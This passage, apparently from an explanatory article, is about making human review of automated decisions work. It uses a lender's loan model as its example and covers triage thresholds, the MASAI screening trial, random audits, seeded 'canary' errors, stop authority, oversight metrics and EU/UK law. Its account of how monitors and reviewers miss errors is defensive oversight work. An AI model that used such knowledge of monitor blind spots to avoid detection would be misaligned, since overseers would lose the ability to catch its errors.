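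Triage also has to take the reviewers' own mistakes into account. Reviewer A, from the earlier example, corrects 60 percent of wrong decisions but also changes 20 percent of sound ones. If both kinds of change matter equally, she does more good than harm only when more than a quarter of the cases she sees are wrong:

0.6 × p > 0.2 × (1 − p), so p > 0.25

Only 7.4 percent of the decisions flagged at the medium threshold are wrong, compared with 33 percent at the high threshold. At the high threshold, the reviewer would fix 150 errors and spoil about 100 sound decisions. There would also be only 748 alarms a month. If reviewers worked the hours that the medium threshold requires, they could spend 72 minutes on each alarm, enough to check payslips and phone the applicant. But nobody would review the 150 further errors that the medium threshold would have flagged.

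Triage by uncertainty can also miss errors that a model makes with high confidence. When the partner website sent annual income in a monthly field, its customers looked rich and their scores would have been well above the cut-off, so a queue of borderline scores would have contained hardly any of them.

For agents, Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a logical piece of work and then showing the reviewer all the resulting changes together. For a fee complaint, the reviewer would see the waiver, the account note and the letter to the customer side by side, after software had checked the account numbers and the spending limit. These items all belong to one case, unlike those in Cigna's batches, so she can judge them against each other.

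### A tested division of work in breast screening

The best evidence that AI can safely redistribute human reviewers' attention comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The system also highlighted suspicious areas.

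*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due.

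| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Under the trial's new procedure, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found more cancers. The main question was whether the lighter workload would lead to more interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The interval-cancer rate under the new procedure was 0.88 times the rate under the old one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, so the new procedure passed because the whole interval was below 1.20. The interval includes 1, so the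 trial does not establish that the new procedure reduces interval cancers.

The extra detections are also hard to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have become a problem) or deaths from breast cancer.

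MASAI does not support leaving 94,625 of the lender's decisions unread. The AI reduced readings per woman from 2.07 to 1.15, but at least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The radiologists were also experts, the image contained much of the relevant evidence, and the researchers could later count missed cancers. The lender has none of these advantages for a refused loan.

A new model version can also change how work is divided under a rule that was tested in a trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial model on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for the older one. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45 percent of interval cancers, which are hard to find. Under the rule used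 in MASAI, more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to a single radiologist.

### A random sample of the unflagged cases

At the medium threshold, the 100 serious errors that the lender's monitor misses are so rare among the 94,625 unflagged decisions that a random sample of 1,000 has a good chance of containing none:

(1 − 100 / 94,625)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 35 percent

If a sample of n cases contains no errors, the lender can still be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the error rate at which a sample of n cases would have only a 5 percent chance of containing no errors. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n. With 1,000 error-free cases, the limit is 0.3 percent, or about 280 errors among the unflagged decisions, nearly three times the true number.

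Samples become more useful as they accumulate. After a year of checking 1,000 cases a month, the lender would expect to find about 13 errors. If it found exactly 13, the 95 percent confidence interval for missed errors would run from about 55 to 175 a month. That range is still wide, and it assumes that the error rate stayed the same all year.

The lender can find errors faster by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold from medium to low would flag another 15,000 decisions, of which 75 are wrong. A sample of 1,000 from this band would contain five errors on average, and would contain none less than 1 percent of the time. The remaining 79,625 decisions contain only 25 errors, but the lender should still sample some of them, because errors of a kind the monitor cannot recognise could be anywhere. To estimate the total number of errors, the lender has to weight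 each band's error rate by the band's size.

All these calculations assume that the reviewer can recognise an error. If reviewer A checked the 1,000 random cases, she would wrongly change about 200 sound decisions and might overlook the one real error. The lender would then believe that a fifth of its unflagged decisions were wrong. An audit sample therefore needs a more thorough check than an ordinary alarm, perhaps with fuller documents and a second reviewer for every apparent error. At half an hour per case, checking 1,000 cases a month would take 3.6 full-time staff. For refused loans, even a thorough check can establish only whether the data were right and the lender followed its policy.

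It helps to mix the random cases into the ordinary queue without marking them. Reviewers who know the monitor flagged a case may look for reasons to confirm the flag, and those who know a case was chosen at random may assume it is fine.

### Planting known errors

A seeded test case is a case with a known error that someone places in a reviewer's queue. It lets the lender check the reviewer's decision against a known correct answer, which it lacks for real cases. Mitchell and colleagues, who call such cases canaries, suggest that when a reviewer misses one, the organisation offer a break, a change of task or retraining.

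Airport security uses the same technique. Software known as threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reacts, and then tells her that the weapon was artificial. This measures her attention during ordinary work. It also gives her more to find, which matters because people tend to miss things they rarely see when searching. But a good score shows only that she recognises the kinds of weapon in the software's collection.

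Suppose the lender gives each of seven reviewers 20 seeded errors a month, which takes about 23 hours of review time in total. If one reviewer catches 12 of her 20, or 60 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for her true catch rate is 39 to 78 percent, too wide to justify ranking her against a colleague who caught 14. If the whole team catches 84 of 140, also 60 percent, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, narrow enough to detect a serious decline.

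Seeded errors have to be as hard to catch as real ones. In the trial by Beck and colleagues, people caught swapped digits far more often than broken definitions, so a lender that planted only swapped digits would overestimate its reviewers. It should also plant sound decisions with known answers, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every seeded error. With both kinds, the lender can calculate how well each reviewer distinguishes sound decisions from faulty ones (d′) and how readily the reviewer rejects decisions (c).

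The lender also has to remove the seeded cases before they trigger a real payment or letter. If these cases share a recognisable feature, such as invented names that sound alike, reviewers will learn to spot the feature instead of the error.

### Deciding first, changing tasks and stopping the system

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the model's answer makes them more independent of it. It also leaves a record of each reviewer's initial decision, so the lender can measure how often reviewers switched from a correct answer to the model's wrong one, and how often they corrected a mistake after seeing the model's answer. Since this takes longer, the lender might do it for a random tenth of a large queue.

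*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another mammography study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a preset level, the examination went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This worked better than conventional reading, but it saves no first readings, so it suits organisations that want to catch more errors better than those that want to cut their workload.

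Rotation addresses fatigue and loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI, and having them regularly do the underlying work unaided. They do not test these proposals together.

Review also has to be bearable for the people doing it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. These were four small workshops about how people experienced the task, but they suggest that reviewing only selected cases may be easier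 on reviewers as well as taking less time.

Reviewers who correct cases one at a time cannot fix a fault that affects thousands of them. If several of the morning's alarms come from the same partner website, someone needs the authority to stop automatic decisions for that website. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which can lead to changing or retraining the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Reviewers of single outputs need a way to refer problems for systemic or compliance oversight. In a medical example, a radiologist corrects one report, while a clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected type of patient and informs the vendor.

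The lender should plan for what happens after it stops automatic decisions. Stopping all of them would leave 3,300 applications a day, or 550 hours of work, for a team of six or seven. Managers who know this will hesitate to stop anything. Stopping only those from the partner website would leave 330 applications a day, or 55 hours of work, which the lender could cover for a short time by borrowing staff and delaying some decisions. The plan also has to name the person who decides. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that two official overseers could each leave the responsibility to the other.

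### Figures that show whether review works

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it cannot establish this. It depends on how good the model is as well as on how good the reviewers are. Reviewer A changes 23.0 percent of the lender's flagged decisions. Two very different developments would lower this to 21.5 percent:

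| | Wrong decisions flagged | Share she corrects | Errors fixed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 400 | 60% | 240 | 23.0% |
| The model improves | 200 | 60% | 120 | 21.5% |
| The reviewer gets worse | 400 | 40% | 160 | 21.5% |

She misses 80 wrong decisions a month in the second row and 240 in the third. Seeded test cases would reveal the difference, because her catch rate stays at 60 percent in the second row but falls to 40 percent in the third.

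No single measure is enough, but they fail in different ways:

| Measure | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | Whether reviewers notice known kinds of error | Seeded errors may be easier than real ones |
| Seeded sound decisions changed | Whether reviewers reject too readily | Sound cases may be too obviously sound |
| Blind second review of changed and unchanged cases | Whether a fresh look supports the first reviewer | Both reviewers may share a misconception |
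| Errors in the random sample | Roughly how many errors the monitor misses | A small clean sample proves little |
| Decisions reversed on appeal | That particular decisions were wrong | Few people appeal, and not at random |
| Time per case | That very fast reviews cannot be genuine | A slow review can still be careless |

Review time is mainly useful for identifying reviews that were too short to be adequate. An average of 1.2 seconds leaves no time to read a patient's file, but an average of ten minutes could include a phone call about something else. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking for patterns, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise.

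They also warn that such data amount to workplace surveillance and that managers may use them to evaluate staff. If a reviewer's pay depends on her catch rate, she has a reason to look for the seeded cases. The lender could reduce this risk by reporting results for the team and using individual results only to offer breaks or training.

These figures omit some of the most important conditions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the model's output and that organisations drop targets for the number of cases cleared, whereas Cigna's scorecards did the opposite.

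### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

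The SCHUFA ruling made it less useful to add a person who approves everything as a way to avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The ruling treated the credit score itself as the automated decision, so a loan officer who refuses nearly everyone with a poor score does not take that score outside Article 22. The ruling does not specify how much independent judgement would be enough.

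The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act allows more automated decisions than the EU rules do, but organisations that make significant ones must inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act sets no minimum time per case, but it is hard to see how signing 50 denials in ten seconds could count as meaningful involvement.

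Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely.

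These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the start date for credit scoring and other stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL explains. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the leasing association Leaseurope.

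A lender could satisfy much of Article 14 on paper with a good interface, a training course and a stop button, without showing that its reviewers catch errors. Seeded test cases and audits would provide evidence of whether they do, and of whether human involvement is meaningful in the UK sense.

### Colleagues, developers and the people affected

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the law and much of the research focus too narrowly on one person and one machine. In her view, the quality of oversight depends on how the professionals who use a system relate to each other, to its developers, and to the people affected by their decisions. She draws on sociological research that treats expertise as something people produce by working together, rather than a fixed skill each person has.

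One of Banks's concerns is that a precise-looking score may discourage professionals from asking a colleague for advice. She offers a theory and does not test whether closer working relationships catch more errors. The lender could still apply it by holding a weekly meeting where reviewers discuss disputed cases with each other and with the people who maintain the system. A reviewer who has seen three odd incomes from one website might learn that two colleagues have seen the same.

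The people affected often have information that was not available to the model or the reviewer. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received a PxDx denial for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, giving the reason that his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer outside the company examined his medical record and found the test justified.

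Appeals are a poor measure of how many decisions are wrong because so few people make them. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. In a letter to the company reported by ProPublica, a member of Congress pointed out that about 80 percent of a different group of Cigna's denials, for treatments that needed advance approval, were overturned. If 5 percent of patients appeal and 80 percent of them win, at least 4 percent of all denials were wrong. The true figure could be as high as 99 percent, because nobody has examined the 95 percent of denials that patients did not appeal.

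An organisation can narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of the decisions that nobody contested. It should also make appeals easy and send the reasons for each reversal to the people who run the monitor. An applicant whom the lender wrongly refused may appeal, but one who received a loan she cannot afford is unlikely to, so the lender has to look for wrongful approvals itself.
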